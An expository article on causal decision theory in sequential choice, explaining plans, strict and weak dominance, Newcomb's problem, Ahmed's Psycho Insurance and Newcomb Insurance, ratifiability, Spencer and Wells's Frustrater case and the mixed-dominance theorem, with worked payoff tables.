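# Dominated plans in sequential choice and causal decision theory

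## What are plans, states and dominance in causal decision theory?

According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the option she expects to bring about the best results, ignoring what her choice would merely indicate about matters already settled. The philosophers Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard, William Harper, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis developed the theory between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. Its main rival is evidential decision theory (EDT), according to which an agent should choose the option she would be happiest to learn she had chosen. CDT has the larger following among those who distinguish the two, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

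Philosophers usually test the two theories on single choices. Sequential choice is the study of agents who choose more than once, where the result depends on all their choices. These agents can compare whole plans as well as single acts. One plan dominates another if it would pay the agent more whatever state the world is already in. Critics of CDT have built cases in which an agent who follows the theory one step at a time carries out a dominated plan. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases count against the theory.

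### Trees, plans and tables

A decision tree is a diagram of a sequential problem. A choice point, often drawn as a small square, represents a moment at which the agent acts. The branches leaving it are the acts open to her, and each route through the tree ends in an outcome. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, contrast this "extensive form" with the "normal form", a table with one row for each option and one column for each state of the world.

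To see how a tree turns into a table, suppose that a coin has already landed and lies under a cup. An agent visits two counters, one after the other. At the first she may pay $6 for a ticket worth $10 if the coin shows heads. At the second she may pay $6 for a ticket worth $10 if it shows tails. Nobody lifts the cup until she has finished. The tree starts with a choice point at the first counter, and each of its two branches leads to a choice point at the second, so there are four routes. A plan is a specification of one act for every choice point the agent may reach while she follows it. (Other authors say "strategy" or "policy".) Her four plans are the rows:

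| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Buy both tickets | −$2 | −$2 |
| Buy the heads ticket only | $4 | −$6 |
| Buy the tails ticket only | −$6 | $4 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 |

A more detailed set of instructions would also include what to do at the second counter if she had departed from the plan at the first. Two sets that differ only in that instruction lead to the same choices and the same payoffs, so the table lists them as one.

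A plan can include choices that depend on what the agent learns along the way. If the clerk lifts the cup between the two counters, the agent can plan to skip the heads ticket and then buy the tails ticket only if she sees tails. Statisticians have long worked with such plans, since a statistical decision rule specifies in advance what to do for each possible set of data. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) takes its framework for choosing these rules from Abraham Wald's 1950 work and adds the question of whether the decision maker will still want to follow the rule once she has seen the data.

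### Strict and weak dominance

One plan strictly dominates another if it pays more in every state. It weakly dominates the other if it pays at least as much in every state and more in at least one. The same definitions apply to single acts. In the table, buying neither ticket strictly dominates buying both because it pays $2 more whichever way the coin landed. "Dominated" alone means strictly dominated.

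Buying both is also a sure loss, meaning a negative total in every state. But a plan can be dominated without being a sure loss. If the agent is given $5 beforehand, whatever she goes on to do, buying both leaves her with $3 and buying neither leaves her with $5. She comes out ahead either way, but buying both is still dominated. A plan can also be dominated even though none of its steps is. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) may contain an example, in which an agent invests and then pulls back. Not investing at all apparently dominates that sequence.

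The first counter becomes an example of weak dominance if the clerk refunds the $6 on tails. Buying the heads ticket then gains $4 on heads and loses nothing on tails, so it weakly dominates not buying it. An agent who gives heads any chance should buy, while one who is certain of tails has no reason to prefer either option.

In statistics and game theory, the older word for an undominated option is "admissible", and a dominated one is "inadmissible". Game theorists usually mean weak dominance. *Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) defines admissibility as the avoidance of weakly dominated strategies, and starts from the standard result that a strategy is admissible if and only if it is optimal under some probabilities that give every possibility a positive chance. The refunded ticket fits this result, since declining it is weakly dominated and is optimal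 only for someone who gives heads no chance. The result holds in general only if a strategy also counts as dominated when a lottery over several strategies dominates it, even if no single strategy does.

### Why the agent must not be able to affect the states

Dominance reasoning goes wrong if the columns are badly chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the example of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. If he is going to pass, he thinks, studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail, it is wasted effort too. Say that a pass is worth 100 to him and that studying costs him 10:

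| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 90 | −10 |
| Don't study | 100 | 0 |

Not studying has the better outcome in each column. But this argument for not studying is plainly bad, because which column he ends up in depends partly on whether he studies.

The solution is to use columns for states that his choice cannot affect. Thoma, in a handbook chapter on decision theory, describes them as conditions outside the agent's control, such as whether the boat she might live on is seaworthy. Gibbard and Harper gave a more precise test, which Dorst sets out in an essay on their version of the theory. A state is causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would hold whichever act the agent chose, or would fail to hold whichever she chose. "Pass" fails this test for any student who would pass if he studied and fail if he didn't.

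Lewis's solution was to build the causal facts into the states. He called them dependency hypotheses: each says in full how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. Leaving out the odd student whom studying would cause to fail, there are three for the exam:

| | Would pass either way | Would pass only by studying | Would fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|
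| Study | 90 | 90 | −10 |
| Don't study | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Nothing dominates anything here, because the middle column favours studying by a wide margin.

In a sequence of choices, the first act may causally affect a fact that the last act cannot. The states used to compare plans must therefore be ways the world may already be that nothing the agent does at any stage can causally affect, such as the state of the coin under the cup.

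### Two formulas for expected utility

When no option dominates all the rest, the agent has to weigh the states by how likely she thinks they are. Write C(k) for her credence in state k, that is, her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and u(a, k) for the value to her of choosing option a when k holds. The causal expected utility of a is the sum over all the states

U(a) = Σ C(k) · u(a, k).

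CDT is the view that a rational agent chooses an option with the highest U. If the student gives the three hypotheses credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, then U is 27 + 45 − 2 = 70 for studying and 30 for not studying, so he should study.

The evidential value of a has the same payoffs and different weights:

V(a) = Σ C(k | a) · u(a, k).

Here C(k | a) is the agent's credence in k conditional on her choosing a. EDT is the view that a rational agent chooses an option with the highest V. If her choice is no evidence about the state, C(k | a) equals C(k), so the two sums are equal and the two theories permit the same choices. This is true of the agent at the ticket counters, because what she buys is no evidence about how the coin fell.

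### Newcomb's problem and the reliable predictor

The sums differ in a problem that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice and set the contents of the opaque box, which she cannot now change. The box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing if it forecast two-boxing.

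| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing strictly dominates one-boxing because it pays $1,000 more in each column. U is therefore $1,000 higher for two-boxing whatever credences the agent has about the forecast, so CDT requires her to take both boxes. If the predictor is 90% reliable, her credence that the million is there is 0.9 conditional on one-boxing, so V is $900,000. Conditional on two-boxing, that credence is 0.1, so V is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000, or $101,000. EDT therefore requires her to take one box.

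The conflict arises even when the predictor is far less than 90 percent reliable, since one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the reliability R exceeds 0.5005. Neal (2026) relies on this in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* when he argues that a real Newcomb problem is feasible today, with a predictor who only exploits statistical patterns in how people choose.

For Neal, a reliable predictor must be right with probability R given that the agent takes one box, and also given that she takes two. High overall accuracy is not enough. If 95 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everybody is right 95% of the time, but taking one box gives an agent no evidence that the million is there.

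The choice of columns matters here, as it did for the student. If the columns are "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", one-boxing pays more in the first and two-boxing pays more in the second, so neither option dominates. But these columns are not states in the required sense, because once the forecast has been made, whether it is right depends on what the agent does.

Philosophers still dispute whether causal or evidential decision theory (EDT) is right. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow argues for the causal theory using a smaller version of Newcomb's problem. The agent picks one of two boxes, L or M, and M always holds $10 more than L. Box L holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take it, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is 90% reliable, the evidential values are 90 for L and 20 for M, so EDT recommends L. Gallow then supposes that she is playing on behalf of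 an orphan, Oliver, who can see into both boxes. She knows that Oliver will beg her to take M whatever he sees, but if she follows EDT, she takes L anyway. One-boxers reply that people who choose as they do tend to end up richer. Causal decision theorists accept this but attribute it to a set-up that rewards irrational choices.

A predictor's forecast made yesterday is a fact about the past, so it counts as a state just as the coin under the cup does. The agent's choice cannot causally influence the forecast, but it is evidence about what the forecast was. This matters for sequential choice because an agent who has acted once may reach her next choice point with different credences about the state from those she started with.

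### Backward induction and ratifiability

A theory like CDT can be applied to a decision tree in two ways. One is to imagine a planning choice, which is a hypothetical single choice among all the plans, and compare the rows of the table. The other is stepwise choice, in which the agent chooses an act at each stage while predicting what she will choose later. Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, holds that only the acts at the present stage are real options, so an agent never actually faces the planning choice.

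The usual method for stepwise choice is backward induction, in which the agent settles the last choice first and works back to the start. She predicts what she would choose at later points and takes those predictions into account at earlier ones (Gustafsson 2022, *Money-Pump Arguments*). Steele and Stefánsson give the example of Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens and would most like to do so unbound, hear them and go home. He foresees that once he has heard the song he will want to stay for ever, so he rules that plan out. That leaves staying for ever or the humiliation of being tied to the mast, and he has himself tied. The song changes Ulysses's desires, whereas in the problem cases for CDT the agent's desires stay fixed but her credences may change.

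An agent's credences can also change as she makes up her mind about a single choice. An option is ratifiable if it still has the highest causal expected utility once she is sure she will choose it. Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea in an evidential theory, and Paul Weirich and William Harper later restated it in causal terms. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who is sure she will take one box has credence 0.9 that the million is there. This makes U $900,000 for one box and $901,000 for both, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because an agent who is sure she will take both boxes still expects $1,000 more from both than from one. Some problems have no ratifiable option. Gibbard and Harper described a man who must spend midnight in Damascus or Aleppo and knows that Death, a good predictor of his movements, will be waiting in one of them. If he is sure he will go to Aleppo,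 he expects Death there and would rather stay in Damascus, and the reverse holds if he is sure he will stay.

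## How can a plan be dominated when none of its steps is?

Gibbard and Harper's traveller faces a good predictor once. Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) describes an agent who faces one and then has a second choice to make. The book defends EDT, and Ahmed says in the preface that its argument consists largely of ways to extract money from people who give causal beliefs a special role in decisions. This case, Psycho Insurance, is the last of them. It involves only small sums of money, but its name echoes Andy Egan's Psycho Button, a case in which pressing a button would kill all psychopaths and probably only a psychopath would press it.

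### From the story to the table

The agent has a button in front of her. A predictor she considers highly reliable has already forecast whether she will press it. Pressing costs her $1 if he forecast that she would press and earns her $1 if he forecast that she wouldn't. Not pressing costs and earns nothing. After she chooses, but before she learns the forecast, someone offers her a bet that it was right. The bet wins her $0.50 if the forecast was right and loses her $1.50 if it was wrong.

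The bet has a positive expected value for an agent who is more than 75% confident that the forecast was right. At 90% confidence, the expected value is 0.9 × $0.50 − 0.1 × $1.50 = $0.30.

As in Newcomb's problem, the columns have to be the two forecasts the predictor may have made, not "right" and "wrong". This means that the same bet pays out in different columns depending on her first act. If she has pressed, it is a bet that he forecast pressing, and if she hasn't, it is a bet that he forecast not pressing. The payoffs for each act on its own are:

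| Act | Predictor forecast pressing | Predictor forecast not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Don't press | $0 | $0 |
| Bet, having pressed | $0.50 | −$1.50 |
| Bet, not having pressed | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Decline the bet | $0 | $0 |

Adding the payoffs of the two acts gives a table of four plans, which also appears in a blog post about the case by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*):

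| Plan | Predictor forecast pressing | Predictor forecast not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press and decline | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Don't press, and bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press, and decline | $0 | $0 |

Two of the plans are dominated. Whichever forecast the predictor made, pressing and betting leaves the agent $0.50 worse off than doing neither, and betting without pressing leaves her $0.50 worse off than pressing and declining the bet. In the second comparison, she loses $1.50 instead of $1.00 if he forecast pressing, and gains $0.50 instead of $1.00 if he didn't. Both dominated plans include the bet, so an agent who used CDT to choose among whole plans would plan to decline it.

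### Why neither step is to blame

No act is dominated when each stage is considered alone. Pressing is worse than not pressing if the predictor forecast pressing and better if he didn't. If she has pressed, betting is better than declining if he forecast pressing and worse otherwise. If she hasn't pressed, the reverse is true.

The same holds if the agent compares plans but changes only one act at a time. Pressing and betting pays −$0.50 in both columns. If she drops the bet, she does worse in one column (−$1.00) and better in the other ($1.00). If she keeps the bet but doesn't press, she also does worse in one column (−$1.50) and better in the other ($0.50). She does better in both columns only if she changes both acts. The other dominated plan works the same way, so each dominated plan differs at both stages from the plan that dominates it.

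The bet is part of both dominated plans, but it isn't a dominated step. By the time someone offers it, the agent has already pressed or not pressed, and the plan that dominates hers is no longer open to her. If she has pressed, that plan is to do neither, and she can't un-press the button. She can still decline the bet, but that leaves her worse off than betting if the predictor forecast pressing. If she hasn't pressed, the plan that dominates hers starts with pressing. Pressing isn't a dominated step either, because it is also the start of an undominated plan.

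The plan loses money because its two steps are opposing wagers on the same forecast, and the second has poor odds. Pressing amounts to a wager that the predictor forecast not pressing, in which the agent risks $1.00 to win $1.00. Betting after she has pressed is a wager that the predictor forecast pressing, in which she risks $1.50 to win $0.50. Each wager's payoff differs by $2.00 between the two forecasts, in opposite directions, so her total is the same under both. She loses $0.50 overall, because she loses $1.00 and wins $0.50 if the predictor forecast pressing, and wins $1.00 and loses $1.50 if it forecast not pressing.

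The other plan is also dominated because of its odds. An agent who bets without pressing the button is wagering that the predictor predicted she would not press, and she risks $1.50 to win $0.50. She could have wagered on the same prediction at even odds by pressing the button.

The two tickets on the coin under the cup combine in much the same way, since an agent who buys both is betting on heads and on tails at poor odds. But a heads ticket is a bet on heads whether or not she also buys the tails ticket, while in Psycho Insurance her first act determines which forecast the later bet is on.

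Because the first act can change the later bet in this way, a plan may be dominated even if its first step dominates the alternative. Ahmed has an earlier case that shows this with a small change. In Newcomb Insurance, the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise. After the agent has taken one box or both, but before anyone opens the opaque box, she must bet on the forecast. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25. Ahmed leaves the transparent box empty, but Neal also considers a version with some money in it. With $10 there, the plans pay:

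| Plan | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "right" | $35 | $35 |
| Take both boxes, bet "wrong" | $185 | −$15 |

Without the bets, taking both boxes would dominate taking one, since it pays $10 more in each column. Yet taking both and betting "right" pays $40 less in each column than taking one and betting "wrong". Both bets win if the predictor forecast two-boxing and lose otherwise, but the agent who took one box wins $75 or loses $25, while the agent who took both wins $25 or loses $75. The two-boxer therefore does $50 worse on the bet, and the $10 in the transparent box offsets only part of that. If that box held more than $50, taking both and betting "right" would dominate instead.

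### Sure losses and other dominated plans

Pressing and betting costs the agent $0.50 whatever the predictor forecast. Ahmed calls the case a "diachronic Dutch book", a set of bets spread over time that together lose money however things turn out.

Betting without pressing is also dominated, but it isn't a sure loss, because it wins $0.50 if the predictor forecast not pressing. A reliable predictor will usually have forecast that for an agent who doesn't press. If he is right 90% of the time about both pressers and non-pressers, people who carry out this plan gain $0.30 on average, while those who carry out the plan that dominates it, pressing and declining, lose $0.80 on average because he has usually forecast that they would press.

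A follower of EDT therefore does not press the button but takes the bet. According to Schwarz, Ahmed thinks this is the correct solution. But this plan is also dominated, so Ahmed can't object to pressing and betting merely because another plan dominates it, and has to rest his objection on the sure loss.

A dominated plan can guarantee a gain, as it did for the ticket buyer who received $5 beforehand. In Newcomb Insurance with $10 in the transparent box, taking both boxes and betting "right" guarantees a gain of $35, but another plan guarantees $75.

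A plan can be dominated even if it makes money. Schwarz formulates a principle behind the simplest argument for two-boxing: don't choose an act if you know it would make you worse off than some alternative you can identify. If the principle applies to plans as well as acts, it rules out every dominated plan. For example, the agent who bets without pressing wins $0.50, but she could have had $1.00 by pressing and declining, and she was in a position to know this from the start.

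### When a table of plans is legitimate

These comparisons are sound only if no act in any of the plans can causally affect which column the agent is in. Psycho Insurance meets this condition because the predictor made his forecast before the agent did anything. Ahmed later restated the case without a predictor, using a lesion that is common among people who choose to smoke and rare among those who don't, but that smoking doesn't cause. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper 2020) reproduces the table. Smoking is worth −1 to a person with the lesion and 1 to a person without it, and not smoking is worth 0. If she smoked, she may then bet that she has the lesion, and if she didn't, she may bet that she lacks it. The four plans have the same payoffs as in Psycho Insurance, and the columns are legitimate because she already has the lesion or lacks it before she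 chooses.

A problem in which the agent can bind herself early shows how the test can fail. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, add a contract to Newcomb's problem. Before choosing her boxes, the agent may pay $300,000 to sign it, and it commits her to paying another $2,000 if she takes both. Suppose that the predictor makes his forecast only after she has signed or refused, and that he knows which she did. It would be natural to reuse the columns from the ordinary Newcomb problem:

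| Plan | Predictor forecasts one-boxing | Predictor forecasts two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | $700,000 | −$300,000 |
| Sign, take both | $699,000 | −$301,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Refuse, take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

By signing, the agent can change the predictor's forecast, and so which column she is in. Once she has signed, taking both boxes would leave her $1,000 worse off than taking one, so a competent predictor will forecast one-boxing. If she refuses and is known to follow CDT, he will forecast two-boxing. Refusing and taking both boxes seems to dominate every other plan, and it beats signing and taking one box by $301,000 in each column. But this argument for refusing is as bad as the student's argument for not studying, because it holds the column fixed.

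To repair the table, the columns need to give the forecast the predictor would make after each first act. This is Lewis's method of building the causal facts into the states. There are four possibilities:

| Plan | One-boxing either way | One-boxing only if she signs | One-boxing only if she refuses | Two-boxing either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 | −$300,000 | −$300,000 |
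| Sign, take both | $699,000 | $699,000 | −$301,000 | −$301,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Refuse, take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Refusing and taking both boxes no longer dominates signing and taking one, because signing and taking one box yields $699,000 more if the predictor would forecast one-boxing only after a signature. If the agent is sure that signing wouldn't make the predictor less likely to forecast one-boxing, then signing and taking one box has the higher causal expected utility when her credence that he would forecast one-boxing only after a signature is above 0.301. Everitt and colleagues' causal agent signs, while their evidential agents have no use for the contract because they would take one box anyway.

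Some of the dominance in the faulty table also holds in the corrected one. An agent who has signed is still $1,000 better off taking one box than taking both, and an agent who has refused is still $1,000 better off taking both. These comparisons hold because the predictor makes his forecast before she takes any boxes, so her choice of boxes can't influence it.

If he makes the forecast before she signs or refuses, her signature can't influence it either. The two columns in which the forecast depends on her signature then drop out, leaving the original table. In that table, refusing and taking both boxes does dominate the other plans, and Everitt and colleagues agree that their causal agent won't sign. The two versions differ only in when he makes the forecast.

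An agent may also influence a forecast without signing a contract, since a plan she settles on early could have the same effect. Neal requires that the participant in Newcomb's problem have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because anything she thinks beforehand might causally affect the prediction. In Newcomb Insurance, Neal's participant may feel sure that her later self will follow her lead, but according to Neal, Ahmed would say that an agent who could actually bind her later self was facing a different problem.

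Independence alone doesn't make a set of columns useful. The result of a coin toss in another city is independent of everything the agent does, but knowing it wouldn't help her predict her payoffs. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains that Lewis called a set of states "rich" if an act and a state together settle so much that adding the dependency hypothesis wouldn't change the value. In the formal model that Everitt and colleagues use, the relevant facts belong to a "hidden state" that, by assumption, the agent's act doesn't causally affect. They say it is still an open question how to decide, in general, which uncertainties belong in the hidden state.

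A table can meet both conditions and still be a poor guide to how much an agent will end up with if she can choose a whole plan. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, adds a coin to Newcomb Insurance, with the transparent box empty. The agent may toss it to decide how many boxes to take, and the predictor can foresee that she will toss it but not how it will land. On the version of CDT that Schwarz finds attractive, an agent who settles both choices at once tosses the coin and bets "wrong", while an agent who makes them one at a time takes one box and bets "right". If the opaque box is full, each expects $125. If it is empty, the coin-tosser expects $25 and the one-boxer loses $75. Whatever the box contains, the coin-tosser expects at least as much as the one-boxer. But her box has only a 50% chance of being full, while the one-boxer's is certain to be full, so she averages $75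 and the one-boxer gets $125.

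## Why does causal decision theory never rank a dominated plan first, and which plans remain?

An agent who used CDT to choose among the four plans of Psycho Insurance would plan to decline the bet, whatever she thought about the forecast. A short proof explains why, and it applies to any legitimate table of plans. Suppose that plan Q pays more than plan P in every state. The difference between their causal expected utilities is

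U(Q) − U(P) = Σ C(k) · [u(Q, k) − u(P, k)].

Every term in square brackets is positive and the credences are weights that add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of positive numbers and must be positive. P therefore can't come first, or tie for first, in a planning choice. Under both forecasts, doing neither pays $0.50 more than pressing and betting, so its U is $0.50 higher whatever the credences.

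The subtraction works because CDT weights the payoffs of both plans by the same credences. EDT uses different credences for each plan, so the payoffs in each state no longer share a common weight, and a dominated option can rank first, as one-boxing does in Newcomb's problem. Spencer and Wells make the same point about CDT and single options in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, but they also argue that a rational agent sometimes chooses a dominated option.

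Q need not rank first, since a third plan may have a higher U. If there are finitely many plans, at least one has the highest U, and no plan dominates it. If there are infinitely many, possibly none ranks first. For example, if an agent can name any whole number of dollars and receive that amount, every plan is dominated by one that names a larger number.

### Weak dominance

If Q only weakly dominates P, some of the terms in brackets are zero. U(Q) is then higher than U(P) only if the agent gives positive credence to a state in which Q does better. Otherwise the two plans tie, and P can share first place. This is why the agent who was certain of tails had no reason to prefer either option when the clerk offered refunds.

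A predictor can produce that kind of certainty. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent receives the $1,000 in the transparent box only if the predictor forecast one-boxing. If he did, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If he forecast two-boxing, both options pay nothing. An agent who is sure she will take both boxes, and who thinks the predictor infallible, gives zero credence to a one-boxing forecast, so for her the options tie at $0. If she thinks he is 90% reliable, she gives that forecast a credence of 0.1, and the expected payoff of two-boxing is $100 higher.

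### Which plans remain in Psycho Insurance

Let p be the agent's credence that the predictor forecast pressing. Pressing and declining the bet loses $1 with credence p and wins $1 with credence 1 − p, so its U is 1 − 2p. The other plans work out in the same way:

| Plan | U | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −0.50 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press and decline | 1 − 2p | $0.80 | $0 | −$0.80 |
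| Don't press, and bet | 0.50 − 2p | $0.30 | −$0.50 | −$1.30 |
| Don't press, and decline | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Pressing and then declining ranks first if p is below 0.5, and declining without pressing ranks first if p is above 0.5. The two plans tie at exactly 0.5. CDT therefore always recommends declining, but whether it recommends pressing depends on p.

A dominated plan never ranks first, but it can rank second. At p = 0.1, the dominated plan of betting without pressing ranks above doing neither, which no plan dominates. At p = 0.9, pressing and betting ranks second, despite its sure loss of $0.50. It overtakes pressing and declining at p = 0.75, the same confidence at which the bet becomes worth taking for someone who has pressed.

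The agent can't simply look up p and read off the answer, because p depends on what she expects to do. Suppose that her credence that she will press is q, and that the predictor is right with probability r whichever she does. Then

p = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r).

If she is sure she will press, p equals r. When r is above 0.5, pressing and declining is then worth less than zero, so she would rather do neither. If she is sure she won't press, p equals 1 − r, and pressing and declining is worth 2r − 1, which is positive for the same values of r. So each of the two surviving plans looks worse than the other once she has settled on it. Each dominated plan looks worse than some other plan whatever her credences, so none of the four is ratifiable.

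### An undominated option that is never best

Each surviving plan in Psycho Insurance has the highest U under some credences, but an undominated option may not have the highest U under any. Spencer and Wells give an example in their case The Frustrater, which Spencer later built into a two-stage problem called Two Rooms. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate her has divided $100 between the boxes. If he predicted that she would take one box, he put all the money in the other, and if he predicted that she would take the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

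| | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Neither box dominates the envelope, because each box pays nothing in one of the columns. But the boxes together hold $100 in every column, so U(A) + U(B) = 100 whatever her credences are. At least one box is therefore worth $50 or more to her, which is more than the envelope's $40, so the envelope never has the highest U. Which box beats it depends on her credences.

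Spencer and Wells think that rationality requires her to take the envelope. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and divides his errors evenly, people who take a box receive $7.50 on average, while the envelope always pays $40. EDT also ranks the envelope first. Spencer and Wells also give a case without a predictor. A commuter knows that one of two highways is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, and that commuters tend to think alike. Whichever highway she picks, the others have probably picked it too, so it is probably the slower one.

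If the envelope held $60, taking it would have the highest U for an agent who assigned probability 1/2 to each of the first two columns, because each box would be worth $50 to her. If the envelope holds less than $50, taking it never has the highest U. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the boxes would also give her $50 on average in every column.

### The mixed-dominance theorem

A mixture is a lottery over options with fixed chances, and its payoff in a state is the average of those options' payoffs in that state, weighted by their chances. In any problem with finitely many options and states, an option is never best if and only if another option or a mixture strictly dominates it. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, proved this for strategies in games, and Bernheim proved it independently in the same year, according to *Rationalizability,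 Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (2024). Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, traces the idea back to Wald's work on statistics in the 1940s.

One half of the theorem follows from the proof at the start of this section. If a mixture dominates an option, the mixture has a higher U than the option under all credences. The U of a mixture is an average of the U of its components, so under any given credences at least one component must also have a higher U than the dominated option. Which component does may depend on the credences, as with the two boxes.

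The other half is easiest to see on a map that leaves out the third column of The Frustrater. Distance east is the payoff if the forecast was A, and distance north is the payoff if it was B. Box A is then at (0, 100), box B at (100, 0) and the envelope at (40, 40). The mixtures of the boxes form the straight line between them, which passes through (50, 50). For an agent with given credences, all the points with the same U also lie on a straight line, and her credences fix its slope. If that line slides north-east, the last option it touches is the best one. The envelope lies south-west of the line between the boxes, so at every slope the sliding line reaches the envelope before at least one of the boxes. An envelope at (60, 60) would lie north-east of the line between the boxes, and the sliding line for even credences would touch it last.

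Suppose no option or mixture dominates P. Then the region of points that are better than P in every state contains no mixtures. This region and the set of all mixtures are both convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in one of them stays inside it. If two convex sets don't overlap, a straight line can always separate them, or a flat surface if there are more than two states. The slope of that boundary gives the credences under which nothing has a higher U than P.

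Battigalli, like Wald and Pearce, instead uses John von Neumann's theorem about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In this game, the agent picks a mixture to gain as much as possible over P, and an opponent picks the state to keep that gain down. If P is undominated, the opponent can find a state for each mixture in which it does no better than P, though he may need a different state for each one. By von Neumann's theorem, there is then a single set of probabilities over the states under which no mixture does better than P on average, so P is best for an agent with those credences. In The Frustrater, the opponent can't do this when P is taking the envelope, because the coin toss gains the agent $10 on average whichever state he picks.

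### When a mixture is a real option

The theorem uses mixtures as a test, and the result is the same whether or not the agent can randomise. Spencer and Wells assume that she can't, or that the Frustrater would detect any randomising and punish her severely. None of her options then dominates the envelope, but the envelope is still never best.

A mixture belongs in the table of options only if she has a device whose result the predictor can't foresee, and if using it doesn't change what is in the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, doubt that people can generally make themselves that unpredictable. They mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in its opponents' moves and has reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

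Even when an agent has such a device, CDT gives no positive reason to use it, because the U of a mixture is an average of the U of its components and so can't be higher than that of the best one. Ahmed objects to this result with a version of Death in Damascus in which the traveller can toss a coin that Death can't predict. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, calls the case Dicing with Death. The coin gives the traveller an even chance of survival, and Ahmed thinks the traveller should obviously toss it. But CDT never ranks tossing the coin above going to the city where the traveller thinks Death is less likely to be.

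How the predictor treats randomisers also matters. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a similar case in which a seller fills the boxes that she expects a buyer not to choose, and they consider what happens if she leaves every box empty when she expects him to randomise. The same change to The Frustrater adds a fourth column, in which both boxes are empty. If the agent's credence in that column is c, the expected values of the two boxes add up to $100(1 − c). Once c is above 0.2, the boxes can both be worth less than $40, so the envelope is best under some credences. If the Frustrater instead emptied the boxes only after seeing a coin, the toss would cause her to get nothing, but the value of simply taking a box wouldn't change, so the envelope still wouldn't be best under any credences.

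The theorem covers only mixtures in which the randomising device is independent of the state, so it doesn't apply when the predictor can foresee the result of the randomising. Schwarz considers an agent in Psycho Insurance who is undecided between the two dominated plans, so she will certainly bet but may or may not press. Suppose the predictor foresees how her indecision will end. She then loses $0.50 if he forecast pressing and wins $0.50 if he forecast not pressing. No plan dominates that pair of payoffs, even though both of the plans she is undecided between are dominated. If she chose between them with a coin he couldn't foresee, her payoffs would be the averages of the two rows, a loss of $1.00 if he forecast pressing and nothing if he forecast not pressing, and she would do better to mix the other two plans.

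### Three senses of "inadmissible"

Besides being dominated, an option can have two other faults that seem to make it inadmissible: it can be never best, and it can fail to be ratifiable. The examples so far differ in which of the three faults they have:

| Option | Dominated by an available option? | Never best? | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press and bet, in Psycho Insurance | Yes | Yes | No |
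| Envelope, in The Frustrater without a coin | No | Yes | No |
| Press and decline, in Psycho Insurance | No | No | No |
| Both boxes, in Newcomb's problem | No | No | Yes |

Every strictly dominated option is never-best, by the proof above. No never-best option is ratifiable, because a ratifiable option has the highest U under the credences the agent would have if she were sure of choosing it. The second and third rows of the table show that the converses of these two claims are false.

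Whether a plan is dominated or never best depends only on the payoffs, but whether it is ratifiable also depends on how accurate the predictor is. If the predictor in Psycho Insurance were right only half the time, p would stay at 0.5 whatever the agent expected to do, and both surviving plans would be ratifiable.

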